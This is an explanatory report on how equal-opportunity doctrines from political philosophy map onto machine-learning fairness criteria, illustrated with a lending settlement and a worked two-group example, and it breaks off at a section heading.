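# Whether equal-opportunity doctrines from political philosophy can be operationalised in machine learning systems

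## The question and the statistical terms it is asked in

Equality of opportunity is the ideal that people should compete on fair terms for jobs, loans, college places and other scarce goods. Political philosophers disagree about what this requires. Some say it requires open competition on merit, others equal prospects for equally talented people, and others outcomes that reflect people's choices rather than their luck. The disagreement now matters in practice because lenders, employers and colleges use machine learning, in which computer models find patterns in past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Since 2016, machine learning researchers have tried to turn the philosophers' doctrines into conditions that a model's decisions can be checked against. It is still an open question how many of the doctrines can be faithfully expressed this way.

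A Massachusetts settlement with a student loan lender shows how the question comes up. Earnest Operations makes and refinances student loans, and it uses models to score applicants. In July 2025 it agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, among other things, that the company had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, so an applicant could lose points because other people from the same college had failed to repay. According to the settlement, the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this input made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Earnest, which denies the allegations, stopped using the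 input in that model in September 2017.

People may mean different things when they ask whether a model of this kind gives applicants equal opportunity. One person might compare approval rates between groups. Another might check whether applicants who would repay had the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A third might ask why certain applicants ended up at colleges with high default rates. Colleges will face the same question about equal opportunity. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions offices across the United States turning to AI for help reading essays and reviewing transcripts.

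### What it is to operationalise a doctrine

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked what it means for a model to be fair "in terms which can be operationalised". Here, operationalising a doctrine means stating it as a condition on data or decisions that someone could check and that engineers could build a system to meet. This involves three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

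The doctrine needs a formula. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, work with this one:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit at stake, such as a loan, and F is its distribution. The letter d stands for whatever justifies treating people differently, and s and s′ are any two values of the traits that should make no difference. Among people who are alike in d, the chances of getting each amount of the benefit must therefore be the same whatever their s. The formula is exact, but people will disagree about what belongs in d and what belongs in s. For example, the college an applicant attended could belong in d, as a choice that is informative to a lender, or in s, as an accident of where the applicant grew up.

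The inputs to such formulas must also be measured, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that many of them are constructs, abstractions such as socioeconomic status that nobody can observe directly. A researcher comparing applicants from richer and poorer backgrounds may use income in place of status, which assumes that the two are correlated and that the income figures are right. Either assumption can be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which counted income over a rolling month. A person who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and could lose benefit as a result.

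Lenders can only estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. The settlement requires Earnest to keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the decision for every application. It requires Earnest to keep default history only for loans that it approved and the applicant accepted, because no such history exists for other applications.

The remaining task is to build a system that meets the condition. Engineers can alter the data before training a model, build the condition into the training, or adjust the trained model's decisions, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. The textbook chapter *Classification* sets out all three techniques. None of them corrects bad measurements, so a system can fully meet the condition even when its data about people is inaccurate.

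Truong and colleagues use "operationalise" only for designing procedures that label and score cases, and call the earlier work of defining the concept "systematising". A wider sense that includes both is more useful for a question about doctrines, because a doctrine can fail to reach a working system at any stage. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over rival definitions of fairness are about what fairness is, even though they look like disputes about measurement. They think people should conduct these disputes openly as arguments about values.

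### From an application to a decision

A model takes *features*, written X, as input. These are recorded facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and grades. Engineers train the model on past cases to predict a *label*, written Y, which is the recorded outcome. Here, Y = 1 is the good outcome (the borrower repays, the student graduates) and Y = 0 is the bad one.

Even a label as simple as repayment involves a choice of definition. In the Federal Reserve's data on credit scores, a case study in *Classification*, a person counts as a bad outcome after falling 90 days behind on any one account, or after acquiring a public-record item or a new account with a collection agency during the period studied. A lender that used a 30-day cutoff would label some of the same people differently.

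The model uses the features to compute a *score*, R, which is often an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The lender then sets a *threshold*, t, and approves applicants whose scores exceed it. Ŷ denotes the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same, it is one half. *Classification* gives the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. This lender breaks even on an applicant with a six-in-seven chance of repaying, so its threshold would be about 0.86.

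A *protected group*, marked by the variable A, is a group such as a race or a sex whose members have a special claim against discrimination. Deleting A from a lender's features rarely prevents discrimination, because the other features together tend to reveal it. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted several models to 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and left out the sensitive attributes. The simplest model still gave members of the disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup favourable outcomes at only 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group.

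This report relies mainly on three rates. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members with the positive label, P(Y = 1 | A = a), where P(… | …) means the probability of the first thing among people for whom the second is true. The *true positive rate* is the share selected among those who would succeed, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), and the *false positive rate* is the share selected among those who would not, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Authors in the technical literature differ on which outcome they call positive. Work on loan default often calls the default positive, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

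The set-up also assumes that each person's outcome is fixed, whatever the lender or college decides. That assumption fails if a college predicts that a student will drop out and then gives her a tutor, because the tutoring may change whether she does.

### Five conditions on groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Five recur often, and each requires some rate to be equal for every pair of groups a and b.

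*Demographic parity* holds when groups are selected at equal rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The condition does not involve the label, so it does not restrict which applicants the lender picks within each group. A looser version allows the lower rate to be as little as 80% of the higher, a figure some writers connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

*True positive parity* compares only the people who would succeed:

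P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

*Equalised odds* adds the same equation for the people who would not, so that true positive rates and false positive rates both match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both conditions. A model that made no mistakes would satisfy both even if base rates differed between groups, but it would then violate demographic parity.

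*Predictive parity* runs in the other direction. It starts from the people selected and compares how many of them succeed:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

*Calibration within groups* concerns the score and not the decision. It holds when a given score goes with the same frequency of success in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Many authors also want that frequency to equal r, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 succeed. The difference is small, since *Classification* proves that any score that meets the weaker condition can be made to meet the stronger one by renaming its values. Ordinary training often produces at least rough calibration within groups, even when nobody aims for it.

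Half a century ago, before these ideas were used in machine learning, researchers on educational testing worked with closely related ones. Under T. Anne Cleary's criterion from the 1960s, knowing a student's group should not improve a linear prediction of later grades from the test score. Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass considered a version of predictive parity in 1971.

### Two groups of 100

With two groups, two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, eight numbers are enough to check whether a rule meets any condition on decisions. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second would succeed if selected. In both groups, a lender or college selects 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would not.

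| | Would succeed | Would not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, selected | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First group, rejected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Second group, selected | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Second group, rejected | 4 | 64 | 68 |

The example assumes equalised odds, so true positive parity also holds, and an applicant who would succeed has a four in five chance of selection in either group. But the selection rates are 50% and 32%, so demographic parity fails. The ratio between them is 0.64, which also fails the 80 percent rule.

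Predictive parity also fails. Of the 50 people selected from the first group, 40 succeed, but only 16 of the 32 selected from the second group do. This is because the same 20% rate of mistaken selection applies to 80 people who would not succeed in the second group and to 50 in the first. If the selection were for loans, a fifth of the borrowers from the first group would default, compared with half of those from the second.

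To test calibration one needs a score. Let the score have just two values, "high" for everyone selected and "low" for everyone rejected.

| Condition | What it compares | First group | Second group | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share selected | 50% | 32% | No |
| True positive parity | Share selected among those who would succeed | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | The same share, and the share selected among those who would not | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
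| Predictive parity | Share who succeed among those selected | 80% | 50% | No |
| Calibration within groups | Share who succeed among high scores, and among low scores | 80% and 20% | 50% and 6% | No |

The lender could restore demographic parity by selecting 18 more people from the second group. But only four of the unselected people in that group would succeed, so at least 14 of the 18 would fail, and the lender's selections would no longer satisfy equalised odds.

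### Two meanings of "equal opportunity"

Hardt and colleagues called true positive parity "equal opportunity" because they thought people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting it. The term now refers both to a family of philosophical doctrines and to one equation. Alcarva reports an "equal-opportunity difference" of −0.165 for the simplest of the lending models, which is a gap in true positive rates, not a finding about opportunity in the philosophers' sense. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the ideal, with references to John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, and in the next sentence moves to the difference in true positive rates. From here on, "equal opportunity" always means the doctrines, and "true positive parity" means the equation.

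The distinction matters because the rule in the example satisfies the equation exactly, but whether the 200 applicants had equal opportunity may depend on why 50 people in one group would succeed and only 20 in the other. That reason can't be determined from the eight numbers. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, think the doctrines and the criteria can be matched, and arrange the proposed kinds of fairness along a spectrum of equal-opportunity doctrines. *Relative notions of fairness*, from the same textbook as *Classification*, finds only loose connections and concludes that none of the statistical criteria has a strong basis in moral theory.

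Four views of equal opportunity have serious defenders. The first holds that a lender or college gives equal opportunity when its rule treats equally qualified applicants alike at the moment of decision, and that a condition on that rule can express everything the ideal requires. The second uses economic models that divide the causes of people's outcomes into circumstances and effort. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) shows that several existing fairness criteria are special cases of such models. The third holds that the decision-maker must also correct for the disadvantages that past injustice has left in applicants' records. The fourth holds that equal opportunity applies to institutions and whole lives. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) draws on a related tradition of thought about equality, which calls for "institutional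 conditions that support self-determination and self-development".

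## What equal opportunity demands: the main doctrines

Every doctrine of equal opportunity allows some people to end up better placed than others, but the doctrines differ on which causes of success are fair. Elford's *Equality of Opportunity*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, arranges them by how many causes they rule out. The least demanding doctrines rule out only legal bars and coercion. More demanding ones add prejudice and then social class, and one of the most demanding rules out everything except a person's own responsible choices. In the formula F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), each step moves something from d, the factors that justify unequal treatment, to s, the factors that should make no difference.

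### Formal equal opportunity

Formal equal opportunity is the doctrine that positions should be open to all and go to applicants on their relevant qualifications alone. Its slogan is "careers open to talents", and its early targets were guild privileges and rulers who gave posts to nobles and cronies. Richard Arneson, who wrote the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, says that in a market economy the doctrine requires firms to publicise jobs, take applications from anyone and choose the person most qualified by criteria relevant to the work. It also requires banks to consider any interested borrower and lend according to the profit they expect from each. A lottery would usually violate the doctrine because it ignores merit, even though it gives all applicants an identical chance.

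Much depends on what counts as a qualification, and usefulness to the employer can be a misleading test. Elford imagines a restaurant owner who has no racial prejudice but whose customers do. Hiring a waiter from a minority they despise would drive customers away, so that applicant is less qualified if the test is the owner's interests. Arneson answers that merit means fitness to advance the *morally legitimate* aims of an enterprise by permissible means, and that pleasing bigoted customers does not count. This seems right, but it means that knowing what predicts profit is not enough to determine what belongs in d.

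Philosophers also disagree about judging individuals by the statistics of their group. Suppose an employer who values steady attendance rejects everyone from a group with a somewhat higher rate of absence, because checking each person's record would cost too much. Arneson thinks this can be consistent with formal equal opportunity, since the doctrine does not require firms to find the best candidate at any cost. Elford points out that people who value open competition for its own sake can object, because the proxy excludes qualified individuals. The same disagreement applies to Earnest, a student lender that scored applicants partly by the default rate at their college. On Arneson's account, using that rate was acceptable if it was a cost-effective way to predict repayment. On the view Elford describes, a reliable borrower from a college with many defaulters has a complaint.

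The best-known objection to stopping at formal equal opportunity comes from an example that the British philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1962. In an imaginary society, warriors enjoy great prestige and have always come from wealthy families. Reformers open the warrior class to everyone and choose its members by a contest of physical strength. The wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors, because everyone else is too badly fed to be strong. A defender of the contest can say that it excludes people for being weak, not for being poor, and that weakness is a relevant reason to exclude them. Williams found this reply hollow, because poverty caused the weakness and the society could do something about poverty.

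The selectors in Williams's example correctly identify who is strong. A model trained to predict success as a warrior would pick the same wealthy applicants, and its predictions would be correct. Making selection more accurate therefore cannot resolve his objection.

Feeding the poor would help, but Elford shows how the problem can return. If the contest also tests swordsmanship, the wealthy may have schools that teach it. If every school starts to teach it, the wealthy can hire private tutors. One possible stopping point is to guarantee everyone *good enough* opportunities to become qualified, though supporters of this view must then say how much is enough. The American philosopher John Rawls demanded more than that.

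### Fair equality of opportunity

Rawls set out his principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it ought to be equally likely to succeed, whatever position in society they were born into. As an equation, for any two social classes c and c′:

P(success | talent, willingness, class = c) = P(success | talent, willingness, class = c′)

Rawls kept formal equal opportunity as one half of the principle, so selectors still choose the best qualified. The other half is a requirement about how people get the chance to become qualified. The two halves can favour different people. Elford describes a tall, well-coordinated person who might have been a superb basketball player but never took up the game. Selecting by native talent would put this person on the team ahead of a less gifted player who has trained for years and is now more skilled. The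 principle makes most sense if society first equalises the chances to train and selectors then choose by skill.

Philosophers disagree about how much equalising this requires. On Arneson's reading, society must cancel every advantage that well-off parents pass on, except genes and ambition. Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, denies that the principle calls for equal chances and takes it to mean that everyone should have opportunities to develop their abilities. An evaluator following Arneson would compare the prospects of different classes, while one following Freeman would check that nobody's opportunities were too poor. The equation above uses Arneson's reading, which is the one most often discussed.

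Rawls's wording mentions social class but not race or sex, the traits that matter most in tests of lending and hiring models. The formal half of his principle already forbids direct discrimination on those grounds, but it does not address subtler effects, such as teachers who expect less of some children and steer them into weaker classes. Elford notes that one might broaden the principle to cover these effects, and most uses of it in machine learning depend on an extension like this.

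Rawls ranks his principles in a strict order. Equal basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote, come first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the *difference principle* third. The difference principle permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Because the order is strict, a society may not accept less equal opportunity in return for higher incomes for its poorest members. Rawls allows one exception, which is that opportunities may be unequal if the inequality gives more opportunities to the people who have fewest.

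*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* (2018) uses the example of judges to distinguish fair equality of opportunity from the difference principle. Fair equality of opportunity allows people with more native talent for the work to have better chances of becoming judges, whatever their class. The difference principle governs how much more judges may earn than other people.

### The family, ambition and talent

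Rawls recognised that families are an obstacle to equal opportunity. Home life affects how motivated children are and how much they gain from school, so equally talented children will have unequal prospects even if their schools are equally good. He asked, "Is the family to be abolished then?" and conceded that the principle, taken by itself, tends toward that conclusion.

One reply is that the family serves other values that justify some inequality. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift distinguish between the ways parents give their children an advantage. Reading bedtime stories gives a child an advantage, but it is also part of an intimate relationship that nothing else can replace. Expensive private schools and trust funds also give an advantage, but parents and children can be close without them. A society could therefore restrict or tax private schools without interfering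 with bedtime stories. Arneson argues instead that parents could do nearly anything they liked if the state gave matching help to every other child of equal talent, though he admits that this would be enormously expensive and probably not worth it.

Elford notes two ways to describe the unequal prospects that remain. One can call them a loss of equal opportunity that is worth accepting for the sake of family life, or one can build the value of the family into the definition, so that they no longer count as unequal opportunity. The first description is better for measurement because it separates the size of the gap from the judgement that the gap is tolerable. People can then agree on the size while disagreeing about whether it is tolerable.

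Arneson rejects Rawls's principle partly because it ignores how people come to have their ambitions. Suppose Sally works hard at school and enters a selective college, while Samantha, equally talented, has no wish to go and skips her homework. This violates no reasonable doctrine of equal opportunity. But suppose a whole society teaches girls that ambition is unbecoming. Sam and Ben become a lawyer and a doctor, while Sally and Samantha, just as talented, become homemakers and checkout clerks. Either woman would have had Sam's prospects if she had been as ambitious as he was, so the society satisfies the principle as Rawls worded it. Arneson proposed amending the principle to require that the upbringing that forms people's ambitions also be free of bigotry and unfairness.

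*In Defense of Rawlsian Fair Equality of Opportunity* replies that Rawls's principle already includes the amendment. Rawls made society's main institutions the subject of his theory because they shape people's aims and character from the start of life. He also wrote that if the burden of raising children falls more heavily on women, this undermines fair equality of opportunity. The reply is persuasive as an interpretation of Rawls, but it does not fix the equation. An evaluator who compared equally ambitious men and women in the imagined society would find no difference in their prospects. To detect the injustice, the evaluator would need separate evidence about how the ambitions arose.

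Arneson also objects that the principle favours the talented. Because it ranks above the difference principle, he argues, "Fairness to talent trumps fairness to the worst off". In one of his examples, highly talented children of upper-middle-class parents have slightly worse prospects than equally talented children of the very rich. This strict ranking seems to require a society to close that gap before it spends anything on raising the incomes of its poorest members.

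The 2018 defence answers first by separating two ideas called meritocracy: that jobs should go to the most qualified, and that talented people deserve greater rewards. Rawls accepted only the first. The defence then borrows the philosopher Thomas Pogge's distinction between priority in designing an ideal of justice and priority in carrying it out. If the priority applies only to the design, a government facing severe poverty and a minor inequality of opportunity may deal with the poverty first.

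This makes the doctrine more sensible but limits what a measurement can tell us. Finding that a society falls short of fair equality of opportunity would not show that this was the most urgent injustice to correct. Arneson (2018) goes further in *Four Conceptions of Equal Opportunity* and suggests that norms of equal opportunity are best regarded as means to other goals of justice, useful in some circumstances but never desirable in themselves.

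The phrase "the same talent" raises a more basic difficulty. Arneson imagines a society of two people, Smith and Jones, that can afford only one type of school. Jones would earn more if the school were intensive, and Smith would if it were relaxed. People can discover talent only through some form of schooling, so there may be no fact about which of the two has more. If "same talent" means responding identically to every possible education, hardly any two people have it, and the principle requires almost nothing, although it looked very demanding. Arneson suggests a looser condition, that people whose capacities to learn are close should not end up with very dissimilar skills and success, but someone would still have to decide what "close" means.

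### Luck egalitarianism

Under Rawls's principle, native talent can affect who gets which position. Rawls agreed that natural gifts are as much a matter of luck as rich parents are, and relied on the difference principle to limit what the gifted could gain from them. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own, so they treat talent itself as a source of unfair inequality.

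The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the central distinction, between option luck and brute luck, in 1981. *Option luck* is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person could have foreseen the risk and declined it. *Brute luck* is how other risks turn out. Someone who buys a share that goes up has good option luck, and someone hit by an unpredictable meteorite has bad brute luck. On this approach, justice requires compensation for bad brute luck and lets the results of option luck stand. Insurance connects the two, because a person who could have insured against a misfortune and chose not to has taken a kind of gamble. Dworkin has refused the label "luck egalitarian".

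Two papers from 1989 turned the distinction into theories of equal opportunity. In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) argued that people should have equal opportunities for welfare, meaning the satisfaction of their preferences. His test uses a decision tree that shows every course a person's life could take and the welfare expected from each. Opportunities are equal when the best option is worth the same to each person, the second-best is worth the same to each person, and so on. People may then fare differently because they choose differently.

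The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen preferred the term equal *access to advantage*. "Advantage" includes more than welfare, and "access" covers a kind of obstacle that "opportunity" tends to leave out. Cohen thought we might say that everyone has the opportunity to become a professional athlete if no rule stops them, but that people with different bodies do not have equal access to that career. He later called his ideal "socialist equality of opportunity".

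The doctrine applies to how people's lives go overall. It allows unequal chances of getting a particular job, so long as the people with worse chances have advantages elsewhere that make up for it. A single loan decision therefore cannot show whether a society meets the ideal. Giving everyone the same odds would not be enough either. Elford notes that an equal lottery for the good things in life would leave some people rich and others poor for reasons unrelated to their choices.

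Choices are also hard to separate from luck. In another of Elford's examples, Sydney has rich parents and goes to university. Miriam, whose parents are poor, takes a low-paid job and earns far less for the rest of her life. Both made choices, but from very different positions. If Miriam needed wages at once to buy medicine for a gravely ill mother, university was hardly a reasonable option, and much of her later disadvantage looks like brute luck. Nobody could tell how much of it was luck from a record showing only that she did not apply to university.

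### Anderson's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson introduced the term "luck egalitarianism" in a 1999 article attacking the view. Part of her objection is that it abandons people who choose badly. She describes an uninsured driver who causes an accident by making an illegal turn. His injuries are the foreseeable result of his own choices, so luck egalitarians would seem to have no complaint if the ambulance crew left him by the road.

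Anderson also objects that the view insults the people it does help. To compensate people for bad brute luck, the state must first decide that their talents, looks or health are inferior. She imagines official letters telling disabled people that the money makes up for their defective endowments. She thinks the point of equality is to end oppression and let citizens relate to each other as equals, and that payments given out of pity undermine this.

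Luck egalitarians can answer the first charge in at least two ways. Elford says that nearly all of them treat the principle as one part of justice, to be weighed against other values, so they can rescue the driver because he needs help. The principle also leaves open how heavy the consequences of a choice should be. Someone who stays at home to care for children ends up poorer because of what the labour market pays, and luck egalitarians can hold that carers should get more. They can also favour a society in which a careless driver pays a fine but never loses his life. These answers work, but they mean that an evaluator needs a theory of what consequences people's choices should have, as well as knowledge of which choices they made.

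The second charge is harder to dismiss. Defenders can reply that the principle specifies which inequalities are unfair, not what officials should write in letters, and that good public services can reduce many of these inequalities without requiring anyone to prove a deficiency. This is true of general policies but less true of a system that decides case by case, which could act on the principle only if it collected evidence of each person's misfortunes. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff makes a related point about unemployment benefits, which is that people who must show that they could not have found work have to reveal, to officials and to themselves, that they lack the talent for it.

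### Two maps of the same ground

The doctrines described so far differ in which causes of success they accept. They also differ in when they apply during a person's life, and two groups of writers have classified them by this second difference.

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin distinguishes three domains of equal opportunity. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) brought them into the machine learning literature. The first is the single decision point, where a lender or college awards or refuses something. The second is development, the schooling and other experiences that make people able to compete. The third is the range of opportunities a person has over a whole life. Formal equal opportunity applies only to decision points, as does Fishkin's "formal-plus" version, which corrects for tests that misjudge some groups. According to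 the paper, Rawls's principle and luck egalitarianism apply to all three domains, and machine learning researchers have almost entirely overlooked fair chances over a lifetime.

A society can be fair in one domain and unfair in another. The warrior society is fair at the decision point but very unfair in development. Arneson describes the reverse, a society in which several ethnic groups are equally rich and powerful and each favours its own. For example, people of Scandinavian descent control the jobs at ski resorts, and people of Asian descent control those in finance. Employers routinely violate formal equal opportunity, yet the effects might cancel out, so that people of equal talent and ambition have equal prospects overall. Auditors would then find discrimination at any one employer, but researchers studying people's careers would find none of the inequality that Rawls's equation rules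 out.

*Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes narrow, middle and broad views of equal opportunity. In college admissions, the narrow view is that a college should treat applicants alike if they are similarly qualified when they apply. On the middle view, the college should also discount differences that come from past injustice or misfortune, by judging grades in light of the opportunities each applicant has had. The broad view concerns the design of society, and holds that governments should fund schools so that children of equal ability and ambition are equally well prepared when they apply.

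The narrow view has little content until someone specifies what makes people similar. An employer could decide to hire whoever will accept the lowest salary and treat equally desperate applicants alike. That would be consistent, but few people would call it equal opportunity. The middle view has no obvious stopping point. Taken to its limit, it would require a bank to lend large sums to people who cannot repay them, on the ground that they could have repaid if not for past disadvantage. The economist John Roemer traces such disagreements to different ideas of "when the competition starts". People may accept the narrow view for a senior post, because the candidates have had decades to prove themselves, but reject it for eighteen-year-olds, who had no say in where they went to school.

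The two classifications do not quite match. The narrow view concerns Fishkin's decision points, and the broad view mostly concerns development. The middle view concerns both, because it requires a college to respond at the decision point to something that went wrong years earlier. This makes it the most contested of the three in debates about models. Arif Khan and colleagues note that by the time a model scores an applicant, it is too late to give her the opportunities she missed. Luck egalitarianism fits the textbook's classification poorly, because even the broad view accepts unequal results that come from unequal ability.

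### Whether freedom of contract belongs on the map

Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that people may do as they like with what they own, provided they do not use force, theft or fraud. On this view, a factory owner may hire only members of his own religion, and a lender may refuse anyone for any reason. Such conduct may deserve moral criticism, but libertarians hold that it violates nobody's rights.

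Arneson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats libertarianism mainly as an attack on equal opportunity, but adds that it can also be seen as a "minimalist conception" of the ideal. Under this conception, everyone is equally free to deal with anyone willing to deal with them, and the state must not interfere. The Jim Crow laws that barred Black Americans from skilled jobs would violate it. Heidari and colleagues, who matched fairness criteria to economic models of equal opportunity, also treated libertarianism as one version of the ideal.

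Arif Khan and colleagues do not count this view as a doctrine of equal opportunity. They compare it to Monopoly, in which players may exploit whatever chances the dice give them as long as nobody cheats. They argue that it equalises nothing and that, unlike all doctrines of equal opportunity, it has no commitment to removing irrelevant and arbitrary barriers.

They overstate the case when they say that nothing is equalised, because equal legal freedom is a form of equality, and some societies have denied it. Elford's thinnest version of formal equal opportunity, which requires only that no law or coercion keeps people out, is close to equal legal freedom. But they are right to leave out the libertarian condition for judging a model, because it applies only to laws and the use of force. A lender that openly rejected every applicant of one race would meet it, so no pattern in a lender's decisions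 could count as a failure.

Some libertarians offer a different argument, which does include a claim about decisions. Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, thinks that competition generally pushes firms to hire the most qualified applicants and to serve any customer who can pay. If so, free markets would come close to formal equal opportunity without any law requiring it. The way to test this prediction is to check firms' decisions against the formal doctrine. But Arneson argues that where many customers and workers share a prejudice, the market rewards firms that go along with it.

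### What an evaluator would have to observe

An evaluator could begin to assess formal equal opportunity using the records that Earnest must keep under its settlement. She could see which criteria the lender used and, for approved borrowers, whether the scores were equally reliable across groups. She would know much less about rejected applicants, and nothing about people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

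Lenders' files lack the information that the other doctrines require. Rawls's principle compares people by class of origin and native talent, and lenders record neither. It also covers everyone in a generation, including the girls in Arneson's example who never thought of becoming lawyers. Luck egalitarianism requires comparing people's whole lives, including the options they turned down.

| Doctrine | What must be equal | What an evaluator would have to observe | Would a lender's files show it? |
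|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian freedom of contract, on Arneson's minimalist reading | Legal freedom to make deals | Laws, and the use of force or fraud | No, and the lender's choice of borrowers has no bearing on it |
| Formal equal opportunity | Treatment of people with the same relevant qualifications | Who could apply, the criteria, applicants' actual qualifications and the decisions | In part |
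| Fair equality of opportunity | Prospects of people with the same talent and willingness, whatever their social origin | Class of origin, native talent, willingness and eventual position, across a whole generation | No |
| Fair equality of opportunity with Arneson's amendment | The same prospects, plus an upbringing free of bigotry and unfairness | All of the above, and how families, schools and customs shape ambition | No |
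| Luck egalitarianism | How well people's lives go, apart from the results of their own responsible choices | Each person's overall advantage, the options she had, the risks she could foresee and what her choices should have cost her | No |

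## First view: a fair rule at the point of decision is enough

Formal equal opportunity requires whoever runs a competition to let anyone enter and to select on relevant qualifications. If equal opportunity demands nothing more, a lender or college can meet it through its own conduct, and the remaining problem is to find the right condition for its decision rule.

A good argument for stopping there is that a lender controls which applicants it approves but not which schools they attended. An applicant who loses a loan to a less qualified rival has a complaint against the lender, but a complaint about bad schooling should go to the government. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call their approach "local" in this sense. They cite the economist Catarina Calsamiglia, who observes that policymakers are usually responsible for equal opportunity in one area, such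 as college admissions or taxes on income. They also concede that many local solutions need not add up to a just society. A defender of the view can accept this and still hold that each institution has met its own obligations.

### Removing the protected attribute

The simplest condition is that the rule must not use the protected attribute. Khan and colleagues treat this "fairness through blindness" as one expression of formal equal opportunity, because a selector who does not know an applicant's race cannot directly hold it against her.

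Blindness to a feature such as race fails because other features tend to reveal it. Computer scientists call this *redundant encoding*. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that sorted people into 66 marketing groups after tracking their browsing, location and shopping. Capital One used the groups, which could stand in for race, to choose which credit cards to show visitors.

Removing information can make matters worse. The American "Ban the Box" campaign sought laws to stop employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage of an application. Khan and colleagues cite field research which found that employers then used group membership to guess who had a record. Young Black men with no record lost out, while White applicants with records got the benefit of the doubt. Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a "gender-blind" algorithm inferred gender from other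 data and treated long-haired men like women.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed a more direct condition, which is that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should receive similar treatment. For every pair of applicants x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two applicants are for the task, from 0 (alike) to 1 (entirely different). M(x) is the set of probabilities of each possible decision for applicant x, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest D is the difference between the two applicants' chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

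The rule has to involve chance, because a fixed cut-off gives two nearly identical applicants on either side of it chances of 0 and 1. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that lotteries are easier to justify when there are many similar opportunities. A decent but unexceptional job applicant who always falls just short of a fixed cut-off might never find work, but would eventually win one of several lotteries. Lenders can sometimes avoid the problem by adjusting the interest rate instead of refusing the loan.

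Giving everyone the same chance would trivially satisfy the condition, so the decision-maker looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss among all those that satisfy it, which computers can do efficiently. Demographic parity allows a lender to equalise approval rates by deliberately choosing the weakest applicants from one group. The condition prevents this because strong applicants from that group must have nearly the same chance as equally strong applicants from any other.

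All of this depends on the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying its availability is among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a small example of the difficulty, in which a company has two jobs and three applicants. Two of the applicants have a year of experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Someone must put a number on the difference the extra degree makes, then compare it with how far each of these two is from the third applicant.

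A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs to compare. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking experts about a small sample of pairs, but no sample can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

The measure can also express very different doctrines. Dwork and colleagues mention admissions offices that add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to changing who counts as similar to whom. A defender of formal equal opportunity and a critic who wants to correct for past disadvantage could both adopt the similarity condition and disagree only about d. The condition therefore makes a doctrine precise once people have chosen it, but does not help them choose.

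### True positive parity

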